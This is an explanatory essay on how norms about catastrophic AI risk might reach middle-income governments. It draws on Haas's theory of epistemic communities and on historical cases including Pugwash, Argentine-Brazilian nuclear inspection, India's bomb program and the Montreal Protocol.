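# How AI safety norms reach states outside the frontier labs' home countries

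## How could an AI safety norm reach a government without frontier labs?

AI safety is the branch of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of it deals with catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale because people misuse it (for example, to design a pathogen or attack a power grid) or lose control of it. The worry centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. The models also affect other countries, whose governments must each decide whether catastrophic risk is their responsibility.

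In political science, a norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave. A norm often begins with a small group of people in a few rich countries and later appears in the laws of states that had no part in drafting it. The route it takes is called a channel, such as a summit, a scientific report, a foreign law that drafters use as a model, or a local expert the minister listens to. The people or organizations that pass the norm on are called intermediaries, and they can change it in the process.

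### Which governments

The frontier developers' home countries are mainly the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has found that every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), counts a wider set of "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects for technical advance, historical importance or heavy citation. For 2025 it credits 50 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

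Those single entries are harder to classify. Google DeepMind is based in London, yet Stanford HAI counts its research under Google in its tally by organisation. Epoch AI, counting large-scale models over all years, credits Britain with 42 and the European Union with 45. Britain, France and Canada therefore host developers without being home to the leading edge. All three are rich, and they matter here mostly as senders and intermediaries of safety norms.

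The receiving states are middle-income countries, meaning those in the World Bank's lower-middle or upper-middle income group. The current limits, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), are a 2025 national income per head of $1,176 to $4,635 for the lower group and $4,636 to $14,375 for the upper. The World Bank's list for the year to June 2026 had 50 countries in the lower group, including India, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Pakistan, and 54 in the upper, including Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, South Africa and Türkiye. People often place Chile, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in the "Global South", but these countries count as high-income, and Rwanda is still low-income.

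Countries cross these income lines for reasons that have little to do with their capacity to govern AI. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains the six promotions of July 2026. Viet Nam rose through exports and Sri Lanka through recovery from its 2022 crisis, but Jordan moved up because its statisticians found the economy to be nearly 10% larger than they had thought, and Togo because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%. The label still matters in practice because it helps determine which countries can get cheap development loans, and so how much a donor can offer them in return for a policy.

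China is hard to classify. Its national income of $14,230 per head is still upper-middle-income, $145 short of the high-income line, according to *A road out of middle-income trap* (2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper China Daily. High-income status would fit poorly with China's image as a champion of the Global South, according to Hindustan Times' *Why China Doesn’t Want to Join the Ranks of the World’s Developed Countries* (2026). But China counts as a home country here, because its labs matter more than its income to the spread of a safety norm. It may also be a channel for such norms, since a Chinese position on AI can have a standing in Jakarta or Addis Ababa that an American one lacks.

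### What the norm requires

The norm requires developers of frontier AI to test their models for catastrophic harm and prevent it, and requires states to ensure that they do.

The norm includes a claim about cause (misuse, or loss of human control), a claim about scale (harm far beyond an ordinary product failure) and a claim about remedy (testing and prevention by the developer, with a government checking). A government may recast the norm in local terms and keep all three claims, which the political scientist Amitav Acharya calls localisation. If a change removes or reverses one of them, the result is distortion. For example, a ministry distorts the norm if it takes "AI safety" to mean protecting children from bad websites.

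Plenty of serious AI policy falls outside AI safety norms. A country may have strict, well-enforced rules on personal data, biased hiring software and the labelling of synthetic images, yet have no view on catastrophic risk.

The second half is an odd duty for a state without labs, because inspectors from Brasília or Nairobi have no authority to enter a company in California. Such a government has narrower options. It can make access to its market depend on evidence of testing, ask developers for their results, train people to read those results, write conditions into public purchasing, or add its vote to an international body that does the checking. Each of these measures is weaker when one country tries it alone, so a middle-income government has a respectable reason to do little, whether or not it believes the warning.

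### Five steps of uptake

Governments adopt norms by degrees, so a yes-or-no measure of adoption is too blunt. Uptake is how far a government has gone in adopting a norm, and a five-step scale covers most cases.

1. **Signed statement.** The government puts its name to a declaration that acknowledges catastrophic risk from advanced AI. This costs a minister's trip.
2. **Vocabulary in national strategy.** The country's own AI strategy or policy paper names the risk. Somebody in the capital had to write the sentence, and somebody else had to let it stand.
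3. **Institution.** A body with staff has the job of studying or testing for such risks. The usual form is an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their dangers.
4. **Binding duty.** A law or regulation obliges developers, or those who bring their models into the country, to test for severe harm or to prevent it.
5. **Enforcement with a budget.** An authority has money and people to check compliance, and uses its powers.

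Only measures that address this particular norm count toward a country's step. A well-funded data-protection regulator puts a country on step five for privacy but does not put it on any step for catastrophic risk.

Each step demands more of a government than the last, so the higher steps are better evidence of conviction, but a government need not take them in order. One that copies a foreign statute wholesale may reach step four before it employs anyone who could explain the clause. Governments can also create institutions quickly without much conviction. In *Introduction*, an article on expert influence, the American political scientist Peter Haas (1992) notes that 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982. He links the spread of such planning bodies beyond the industrial countries to decolonisation and the copying of Western development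 models. A count of agencies doesn't show which governments had come to worry about pollution and which thought a modern state ought to have an environment ministry.

### Four reasons for adopting it

Two governments on the same step may have got there for different reasons, and the reason affects whether the policy lasts. Researchers who study how policies spread list these reasons differently, but four are enough for most cases.

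| Reason | Why the government acts | Sign to look for | Sign against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Officials come to believe that the harm is possible and the remedy useful | Policy changes after advice and without payment, and officials can state the causal argument | Officials repeat the conclusion but cannot say how the harm would come about |
| Inducement | Somebody pays, in money, computing power, training or status | Action follows an offer, and its wording tracks the terms of the offer | The policy outlives the money |
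| Pressure | Somebody threatens a cost, such as lost market access | Action follows the threat and goes just far enough to lift it | The government goes well beyond what the threat required |
| Imitation | Officials copy a neighbour or a prestigious state | Definitions reappear word for word, even where they fit local law badly | Drafters depart from the model and give reasons |

Persuasion is the hardest route to show, since every government says that it acted on the merits. One sign of it is that a government adopted the norm when no one was paying it to, which rules out simpler explanations. The other is that its officials understand the causal argument and can explain, for example, why a model that passes ordinary quality checks might still help someone make a weapon, or why a developer's own assurances might not be enough.

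Motives can also be mixed, and they can change. Leaders sometimes call in experts to lend respectability to a policy they want for other reasons, as Haas observes, and they can share the blame with those experts if the policy fails. Yet some of these experts have won the argument and moved policy in a direction the leaders never intended. The same could happen with AI: a government might copy a foreign law for the sake of appearances, then be convinced of its value by the people it hired to administer it. So it makes sense to identify the reason for each step separately and record when it applied.

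### Haas's model of expert influence

Haas's article, which opened a special issue of *International Organization*, gives the best-developed account of persuasion across borders. Haas argued that when officials do not understand a technical problem well enough to know what their interests are, they turn to specialists, whose view of the problem then shapes what the state wants. Most theories of international relations at the time assumed that a state knows its interests and pursues them.

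His name for the specialists is an epistemic community. He defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and competence in a particular domain, who have an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge there. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

1. **Principled beliefs**, the values that give them a reason to act. In AI safety this might be the belief that avoiding mass casualties justifies a slower release.
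2. **Causal beliefs**, an account of how certain practices lead to the problem and how policy could alter the outcome.
3. **Notions of validity**, agreed criteria for weighing evidence in their field: for AI, how much a laboratory test of a model reveals about its behaviour in the world.
4. **A common policy enterprise**, a set of practices towards which they direct their competence, such as testing before release.

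This combination sets the group apart. Members of an interest group have a common goal but need not share an understanding of causes. Economists as a profession share methods but not a goal, though a school of development economists with a programme might qualify as an epistemic community. According to Haas, bureaucracies work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. As a practical test, he suggests that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence contradicted their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. M. J. Peterson's study of whaling politics in the same issue distinguishes the whale scientists from both the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners.

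The experts' influence doesn't show that they are right. Haas says that such communities supply agreed knowledge, which is not necessarily true, and that he is interested in their political influence. Explaining how worry about AI spread to a finance ministry would not settle whether the ministry ought to worry.

**Uncertainty** comes first in the causal sequence, and Haas describes two kinds. In one, a state cannot reach its goals without knowing what other states will choose. In the other, an action has many consequences and officials can estimate only some of them. Officials in that position can list possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. They do not always notice how little they understand, so it often takes a crisis or a failed policy to make them seek help, and sometimes the experts' own findings are the shock that prompts them. Uncertainty gives experts an opening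 because leaders can no longer tell which allies and strategies will keep them in power, and because established procedures stop working.

In theory, a government without frontier labs fits Haas's account of uncertainty well, because companies and officials in other countries make the decisions that determine its exposure. But its officials must recognise that they are uncertain. A minister who is sure that AI is a matter of jobs, growth and catching up is not uncertain in Haas's sense, however little the ministry knows about frontier models, and has no reason to seek expert advice. Haas also notes that officials can use uncertainty to delay, asking for better probabilities to justify waiting until the problem is somebody else's.

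The next stage is **interpretation**. Officials want an account of a process and where it leads, rather than raw data or guesses about other governments' intentions. Such an account always reflects the outlook of the experts who write it. Experts can trace causes and effects, show how one issue affects another, help a state work out its interests, and draft policy. Much of their influence comes from ruling out options before a politician sees them, by explaining which courses of action will not work. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power".

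**Institutionalisation** makes expert advice last. Experts take posts in ministries, regulators, advisory boards and international secretariats, and these offices adopt their view of the problem. The ideas can then spread from one such office to other states through the decision makers the experts have influenced. Haas expects a network that spans countries to have a more sustained influence than a purely national one, though a national one may be enough. In the same special issue, Emanuel Adler traced the arms control regime of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to a community of experts based in the United States.

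### Why a post in the ministry counts for so much

Haas doubts that good, widely agreed evidence is enough to persuade states. He points to the many cases in which states reacted differently to the same agreed evidence, including in studies of how American, British and Canadian regulators handled the same pesticides. He also complains that earlier research had never explained how reluctant states come to accept a causal argument that conflicts with their own idea of their interests. He infers that knowledge gets applied when the people who have it gain bureaucratic power and use it.

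A norm can enter a government through the routine work of an insider, who writes the background paper, briefs the delegation, sits on the drafting committee and is still there after the conference ends. An outside expert, however eminent, gets only a meeting. The insider's choices then tend to last, because organisations seldom reopen old choices unless a crisis forces them to. Haas gives the example of a Norwegian ministry that in the 1970s applied its earlier safety rules for tankers to offshore oil rigs, so whoever wrote the tanker rules had unknowingly written the rig rules too.

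Individual appointments should matter more where the civil service has few staff. If a ministry of communications has a handful of people on AI, one appointment can decide whether the national strategy mentions catastrophic risk. The ministry may lose that concern when the person leaves, which is a reason to distinguish an individual's post from a permanent unit with its own staff.

Posts also leave records that a researcher can follow. Haas recommends looking for names that recur on delegation lists and in the bylines of background reports, then reading what those people published before they had influence, to learn what they already believed. The slower work is showing which plausible outcomes their influence ruled out and testing rival explanations. He recommends comparing countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and the years before it arrived with the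 years after. Few studies of AI policy could meet that standard yet, if only because so little time has passed since such communities arrived.

### Where power sets the limit

Haas writes that a network of specialists may do much to shape particular policies, but how far states follow the specialists' preferences still depends heavily on the distribution of power among states. He bases this partly on John Ikenberry's study, also in the special issue, of the British and American economists who helped design the post-war economic order. Those experts could agree only in areas removed from day-to-day politics.

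Three of his other cautions bear on AI. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, officials tend to decide on political grounds. As an issue gains prominence, it becomes high politics, and the quiet links between specialists in different governments weaken. An AI disaster might therefore do less to persuade ministers than some people hope, because it would also bring in presidents and defence staffs, who have their own advisers. Agreement among experts also need not favour joint action. In talks on international commodity markets, the new knowledge showed that cooperation would bring no joint gain, and the talks collapsed.

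Other critics have gone further. In her study of the ozone negotiations, Karen Litfin gave more weight to how advocates framed the science than to the scientists' consensus. Haas himself notes the democratic objection that leaving decisions to specialists shuts the public out. That objection is stronger when the specialists are foreigners or owe their training and funding to institutions abroad.

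The cases in the special issue include superpower arms control, central bankers and an Anglo-American settlement, in which experts had access to governments that could make things happen. A middle-income state usually lacks that power. It can be fully convinced and still unable to change the outcome, or it can comply without being convinced because a larger state insists. Still, the studies Haas cites of expert groups that changed what a state wanted include Adler's earlier work on Brazil's domestic computer industry. That precedent suggests local experts could also influence a middle-income state's position on AI safety. But Brazil was trying to build up its own technology, and the local experts with influence over technology policy may likewise be the ones whose programme is to catch up.

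### Cross's revision

Two decades later Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argued that scholars had applied the idea too narrowly, mostly to single cases about scientists. She proposed four changes. First, communities vary in strength, and she hypothesizes that cohesive, highly professional ones persuade more, which she asks comparative research to test. Second, uncertainty covers more than sudden crises. Third, governments and experts often work closely together, so officials may belong to the community themselves. Fourth, the knowledge need not be scientific, so diplomats or soldiers with shared professional training can also form an epistemic community.

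Her review of the earlier literature is as useful as the revision. Critics had objected that experts often lack access to the people who decide, may be serving their own careers or their country's strategic interests, and end up bargaining like everyone else. Other studies had found that experts tend to have more influence when they can reach top decision makers, their rivals are weak or divided, they have good numerical data, the problem lies in nature rather than society, and their aims fit existing institutions. They also have more influence early on, before the terms of the debate are settled.

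Judged against that list, catastrophic AI risk looks like a difficult case. The danger arises from what companies and users do with a technology, and much of the argument concerns events that have not happened and so have no statistics. The norm may also fit poorly where the ministry in charge exists to promote the digital economy. But many governments have not yet settled their policy, and experts can still shape the terms of debate.

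### Four questions to ask of any government

Haas's model, with Cross's amendments, comes down to four conditions that an outsider can check.

1. **Are officials uncertain?** Look for commissioned reviews, requests for briefings, or public admissions that existing policy does not cover the problem. A confident plan to use AI for growth, with no such requests, suggests that nobody has asked the question.
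2. **Do the experts agree?** They need to agree on the cause and the remedy as well as on the existence of a risk, and the relevant experts are the ones this government listens to. If the country's own computer scientists dismiss what foreign researchers say, officials are hearing a split.
3. **Are the experts in office?** Check ministries, regulators and delegations for people who held these views before their appointment, and see whether the post survives them.
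4. **Does power leave room?** Ask what the policy would cost the government with its investors, its lenders, its main supplier of AI and its larger allies, and who at home would lose by it.

Together, the four conditions give a rough forecast. If officials are uncertain and the experts agree but none of them holds a post, the likely result is a signature and perhaps a paragraph in the strategy. If experts hold office and have room to act, the country could go as far as creating an institution or a binding duty. If a country goes that far when its officials are not uncertain, the experts disagree and none of them holds a post, inducement, pressure or imitation is the more likely explanation. A lack of room to act can prevent adoption even when the other three conditions are met, and it is the condition a middle-income government controls least.

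## Did Pugwash change minds outside the superpowers?

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are the best-known international attempt by scientists to warn governments about a catastrophic technology. They began in 1957 as private meetings on nuclear weapons between scientists from the communist and Western blocs. In 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders. Most research on their influence concerns the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned most of the weapons. Their record in countries such as Argentina, Brazil and India is a better precedent for a norm that has to reach middle-income governments.

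### Private talks by invitation

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific proved far more powerful than planned. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and became a worldwide public issue. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and nine others, that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Russell wanted signatories from the political left and right, and Rotblat later recalled that the communist and developing countries had few Nobel laureates to ask. In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met at a steel magnate's estate in the Canadian village of Pugwash.

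According to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (2018), a small Continuing Committee chose the topics and the guests, who could attend only by invitation and came as individuals rather than government delegates. They talked in private for three to five days and afterwards published a statement of findings and broad recommendations. The committee also sent the proceedings and, from 1959, a newsletter to heads of state free of charge. In 1967 Rotblat described the conferences as an unofficial channel for airing ideas before governments took them up. Diplomats now call this kind of meeting Track II dialogue.

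To establish itself in more countries, the committee called for national groups. Ten existed by 1962, twelve more by 1967, and more than 30 exist now, according to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* Each group followed nuclear developments at home and reported to the committee. In several countries the national academy of sciences handled relations between the group and the government.

Many participants also advised their governments, as the organisers wanted. In their introduction to a 2020 collection on the early conferences, Kraft and Sachse write that senior American and British members looked for Western scientists with ties to the political establishment, partly to support the claim of neutrality and partly to gain links inside government. *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025) cites Rotblat's view that the meetings were never purely academic, because most participants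 had some access to policymakers.

Pugwash participants were supposed to speak only for themselves, but this was only partly true in practice. Chinese and Czechoslovak officials vetted their scientists, gave them instructions and debriefed them afterwards. In the early 1960s the US State Department barred some government advisers from pursuing separate talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices. A scientist close to officials is more likely to get a foreign argument heard at home, but is less free to accept one.

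### An American theory that reached Moscow

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) explains how the superpowers came to share an understanding of nuclear arms control. Adler argues that because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, leaders' expectations of one came from theories and models. The subject was technical enough that specialists had to develop these, and a community of American scientists and strategists did so. Officials weighing catastrophic AI risk similarly have to rely mostly on specialists' theories and models.

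One of the community's main claims, which ran against common sense, was that a system for shooting down missiles could make war more likely, because each superpower was safer if both could retaliate after an attack. A country with a good missile defense might strike first and trust it to stop whatever missiles its victim had left. The other side would anticipate this and build more missiles.

The American government then adopted the theory as the basis for its negotiations. Adler stresses that experts within a single country developed the theory and won official backing for it. He describes several factions among these experts that agreed on enough to stay united against their rivals. Finally, at Pugwash and through similar contacts, American experts explained the reasoning to Soviet scientists who had access to their own leaders. In 1972 the two governments wrote the idea into the Anti-Ballistic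 Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

Adler and Haas (1992) write that expert communities can invent policies and carry them abroad, though cooperation may need a state's power behind it. In nuclear arms control, that state was the United States, which had an arsenal to bargain with.

The best evidence from the Soviet side comes from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party and the Foreign Ministry for his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999). In his introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852*, Evangelista (2019) recalls that Soviet participants did not at first accept the logic of mutual deterrence, and that their American colleagues worked hard to persuade them that both sides should limit or ban missile defences. This looks like persuasion, since the Soviet scientists were opposed at first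 and changed their minds after years of argument.

Evangelista singles out a report that Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted in September 1972 on the group's first fifteen years. He wrote it to justify further government support, so he had every reason to claim influence. The report is therefore better evidence of what he thought would impress his superiors than of what had changed their minds. Evangelista also argues that the political thaw after Stalin's death made the scientists' dialogue possible, so the Kremlin had begun to open up before the dialogue started.

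### How much did Pugwash cause?

Tim Street (2025), the secretary of British Pugwash, credits Pugwash with contributing to the treaties on nuclear testing, missile defence, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological and chemical weapons. One of his examples is the "black box", a sealed set of instruments for detecting underground explosions, which American and Soviet scientists developed at a Pugwash meeting in 1962. He writes that the meeting influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But the treaty left underground testing legal because governments had failed to agree on how to check a ban, which was the hardest part of the problem and the part the black box was meant to solve.

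Kraft and colleagues are more cautious. They conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion around governments and may have influenced their policies directly. Many of the records remain classified, the conversations were informal, and insiders wrote much of the older history. Governments also used the conferences for their own purposes. China's leaders, for example, treated them as a way to improve the country's image while it developed its own bomb.

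They also doubt that Pugwash was an epistemic community in Haas's sense, since its members did not share enough beliefs. Japan's scientists, like its public, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet participants started from deterrence, which many Japanese thought treated the balance of terror as an axiom. The norm that went into the 1972 treaty was therefore the superpowers' version. A country without nuclear weapons could send participants and still have little effect on what the group considered realistic.

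### The delegates from everywhere else

A researcher could count attendance by country from Pugwash's full list of participants for 1957 to 2007, but the published totals are enough for a rough estimate. China was the only developing country among the ten countries represented at the first meeting, and nobody came from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The London conference of 1962 had 175 participants from 25 countries, and the Munich conference of 1977 had 223 from 47, so attendance grew by about a quarter while the number of countries nearly doubled. There were fewer than 47 industrial countries in the world, so the 1977 figure must include a fair number of developing ones, though many probably sent only one or two people.

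Scientists from Asia, Africa and Latin America had less say in running Pugwash. Its first Continuing Committee consisted of three Britons, an American and a Russian. From 1962 one seat went to either India or Japan, but none was reserved for Africa or Latin America. In January 1967 Pugwash held a regional conference in Melbourne with scientists from India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia and Ceylon, among others.

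The new members brought their own subjects. Christiansen and Simonen list a 1965 meeting in Addis Ababa on science to aid developing countries, a 1975 meeting in Cairo on peace and development in Africa, and the 1976 annual conference in Madras on development, resources and world security. By the 1980s, meetings in Lusaka, Campinas and Lima covered African crises, the effect of East-West conflict on the Third World, and foreign debt. Smaller countries also used the 1965 and 1966 conferences to criticise the United States over Vietnam.

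These themes remained marginal for a long time. Frank Barnaby's *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* still described development as a recent addition, more than twenty years after the Addis Ababa meeting. In 2002 the Indian agricultural scientist M. S. Swaminathan became president, and diplomats from Sri Lanka and Brazil later held the post. The organisation turned towards conflicts in the Middle East and South Asia, and some older members complained that arms control between the big powers had become a lower priority. Scientists from developing countries seem to have had a clearer effect on Pugwash's agenda than Pugwash had on their governments' actions.

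The network did once reach the leadership of a poor country. In June 1967 three French, three American and two Soviet scientists met Rotblat in Paris and worked out a formula for stopping the escalation of the Vietnam War. Two of the French participants had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh and carried messages between Washington and Hanoi, with Henry Kissinger on the American side. Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, later credited these contacts with preparing the ground for peace talks. But they were passing on terms for a bargain, and nobody was trying to change how Hanoi thought about war.

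### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were rivals, both under military rule for much of the decade, and both had nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. Neither had joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and asks all others to renounce them. Today the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), the only joint body of its kind between two states, carries out more than a hundred inspections a year at 75 facilities in the two countries.

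Engineers argued for nuclear cooperation between Argentina and Brazil long before the two countries' presidents accepted it. The archival history *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025) describes visits by Brazilian engineers and officers to Argentina's Atucha nuclear plant in 1973 and 1974. The plant's director, Jorge Cosentino, told them that the countries could learn from each other's reactors and show the world that neither wanted a bomb. Within months, Brazil's foreign minister put the same case to President Ernesto Geisel, who wrote on the memorandum that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled other disputes, including one over the Itaipu dam.

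Foreigners also proposed inspection schemes. In 1974, West German diplomats, who were negotiating to sell Brazil reactors, suggested a South American inspection body modelled on the European one, but Brazil did not pursue it. In 1977 the US congressman Paul Findley proposed that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other. Argentine officials liked the plan, partly because it might ease their difficulties with Canada, a major nuclear supplier, but Brazilian officials dismissed it as one citizen's initiative.

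A treaty settled the dam dispute in 1979. In 1982 Brazil quietly helped Argentina during its war with Britain over the Falklands (Malvinas), and both armed forces began to worry more about threats from outside the continent than about each other. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Also in 1985, President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina proposed a system of mutual control, and the two governments set up a joint working group on nuclear policy.

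The political scientist Sara Kutchesfahani gives the fullest account of the experts' part. In *Nuclear Engineering International* (2012), she describes a community of Argentine and Brazilian specialists that began to form between 1965 and 1980. They first united in opposition to the international non-proliferation regime, which both countries considered unfair. After 1980 the community turned towards cooperation, and the working group gave it an official forum. Scientists from the two nuclear energy commissions met there with diplomats every 120 days, alternating between the countries. They exchanged technical information, assured each other that their programmes were peaceful, and designed a system of mutual inspection. Physicists in both countries also campaigned publicly against a bomb, but the working group gave the experts regular access to decision makers, which Kutchesfahani considers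 crucial.

She claims only that the experts helped, in part, to turn rivalry into cooperation. The presidents settled some of the most important points themselves. In 1990 Fernando Collor, Brazil's first directly elected president since the dictatorship, publicly closed a secret nuclear test site by throwing a spadeful of lime into it. That December he and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, announced that they wanted an independent agency to run the inspections. According to *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, this surprised the scientists drafting the common accounting system, who had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. If an inspector from a neutral agency found something wrong, the finding would not immediately become a quarrel between the two governments.

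This is a clear case of localisation. Argentina and Brazil kept the norm's central claim, that states should forgo nuclear weapons and let inspectors check, but at first rejected the treaty the great powers had built around it. In 1991 they signed an agreement with ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that also opened their facilities to IAEA inspectors. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Neither Kutchesfahani nor the archival history traces this to Pugwash. The important contacts were between the two countries' nuclear commissions, some of whose staff knew each other from a training course.

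### India took part and built the bomb

India had better connections to Pugwash than almost any other developing country. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru led international calls to end nuclear testing in the 1950s, and the Indian city of Udaipur hosted Pugwash's annual conference in January 1964. Vikram Sarabhai, who took part in Pugwash, ran India's Atomic Energy Commission from 1966 until his death in 1971 and doubted that a bomb would make the country safer. On Haas's account, the network should have been well placed to influence Indian policy, because one of its members held the most important post in the field.

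The institution did not come to share Sarabhai's doubts. Scientists at the country's main nuclear laboratory kept working towards an explosive device while he was in charge. After his death Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a test, and in May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Less than two years later Pugwash held its annual conference in Madras. India tested weapons openly in 1998 and Pakistan followed within weeks. When Pugwash held its next Indian conference, in Agra in 2002, it was arranging talks between Indians and Pakistanis about the dangers of a nuclear South Asia.

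The four conditions drawn from Haas separate the cases fairly well, although they do not show that the experts made the difference.

| Condition | Soviet Union to 1972 | Argentina and Brazil, 1980–1991 | India, 1964–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were officials uncertain? | Yes, about whether missile defence made them safer | Yes, about each other's intentions | Less so after China's first test in 1964 |
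| Did the experts agree? | Increasingly, after long argument | Yes, on peaceful use and on resisting the 1968 treaty | No |
| Were they in office? | They had access to leaders | Yes, in a permanent joint committee | Yes, but the bomb's supporters outlasted its main critic |
| Did power leave room? | Yes, for a bargain between equals | Yes, once the rivalry had eased | Little, with China armed and Pakistan hostile |

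India's case shows a gap in how people usually apply the model. India had a cohesive group of experts who held official posts and shared a programme, but that programme was to master nuclear technology, which politicians in many countries then saw as a mark of modernity and national standing. Expert influence can therefore work exactly as Haas describes and still push a government away from a safety norm, even if that government sends excellent people to international safety meetings.

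### Rival explanations

The return of civilian rule is the most popular alternative explanation for Argentina and Brazil, and the timing fits. But the two countries settled the dam dispute and signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement while generals still ran both. Elected governments also carried out India's tests of 1974 and 1998, which weakens the explanation further. In Brazil, control over the armed forces may have mattered more than civilian rule itself. José Sarney, the first civilian president, postponed a formal inspection system because the military constrained him, and the system came only when Collor was strong enough to end the secret programme.

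Others attribute the agreement partly to economic incentives. Menem and Collor were opening their economies and wanted good standing with foreign governments and investors. But India also began to open its economy in 1991, and it tested nuclear weapons seven years later.

Differences in security explain the contrast best. By the late 1980s Argentina and Brazil had no serious quarrel left, while India had lost a border war to China in 1962 and fought several wars with Pakistan. If that is right, the experts had little influence on whether the two South American governments gave up the option of a bomb, and more on how they did it. By 1990 the specialists had spent years visiting each other's plants and working out how to account for nuclear material. When the two presidents wanted an agreement, the people who could draft the technical part already knew one another, and they set up the common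 system in about a year. Geisel had heard much the same case for cooperation in 1974, but the dispute over a dam was still unresolved then and there was no joint committee to keep working on the idea.

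## Why did developing countries join the ozone treaty?

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which looks after the treaty, counted 193 members in its *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2008). Political scientists often cite it as a case where experts changed what states wanted. That is a fair description of the United States, but it fits India, China and most other developing members poorly because they had few ozone scientists and objected mostly over money, time and technology.

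### The chemistry and the people behind it

Ozone is a form of oxygen that collects in a layer high above the ground and absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are stable and safe to handle. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was dangerous because it lets CFCs last long enough to drift up into the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, releases it and then reacts with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

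The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and British scientists detected a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1984, according to a timeline by Bass Connections, a Duke University programme. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation that required no cuts in CFCs.

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Peter Haas gives much of the credit for the cuts in these chemicals to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people he had in mind. Of the 14 it names, ten worked in the United States, including Rowland and Molina in California, Michael McElroy at Harvard, Robert Watson at NASA, Lee Thomas, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, and Richard Benedick, a senior official at the State Department. Two more worked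 at the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in Nairobi, including its executive director, the Egyptian microbiologist Mostafa Tolba. The other two were in West Germany and Britain.

These people gathered evidence, took it to governments and CFC makers, and helped both write their policies. Haas describes methods ranging from persuading individuals to capturing decision-making channels. His sources show that few agencies were involved. NASA worked with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and others on a three-volume scientific assessment. The EPA and UNEP jointly published a study of the effects of ozone loss in August 1986, and the State Department set out its principles for a treaty that November. In 1987 UNEP gathered scientists to compare their models' predictions under different control strategies.

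Haas argues that the expert community had its greatest effect through the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Once those two had changed position, every other government and company had to decide in changed circumstances. So even on the account most favourable to experts, many states responded to a shift in the market and in American policy. Haas also did his more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and at UNEP's headquarters, and we can learn a good deal about Washington from them but little about Delhi or Beijing.

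### Litfin's reply

In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin argues that framing was important, basing her case on "knowledge brokers", intermediaries between researchers and politicians who put the science into a form officials could use. She saw knowledge and power as shaping each other. India Environment Portal's review of her book, *Science backs the politically correct*, concludes that Haas's approach is incomplete.

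The dates support her on one point. When governments signed the Protocol, committing to halve CFC output, scientists agreed on the basic chemistry but had not settled what caused the Antarctic hole, the most alarming piece of evidence. In October 1987, a month after the signing, McElroy told a Senate committee that there was no longer reason to doubt that chlorine gases were largely to blame. A joint assessment by WMO, NASA and UNEP confirmed the link in 1988 and 1989.

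Officials could also choose which of the models' projections to emphasize. In one comparison that Haas cites, the projected harm to public health was 90% greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%. Nobody could know how fast emissions would grow over the next century. An official could make the danger look nearly twice as large, without saying anything false, by putting the higher projection on the first page of a briefing.

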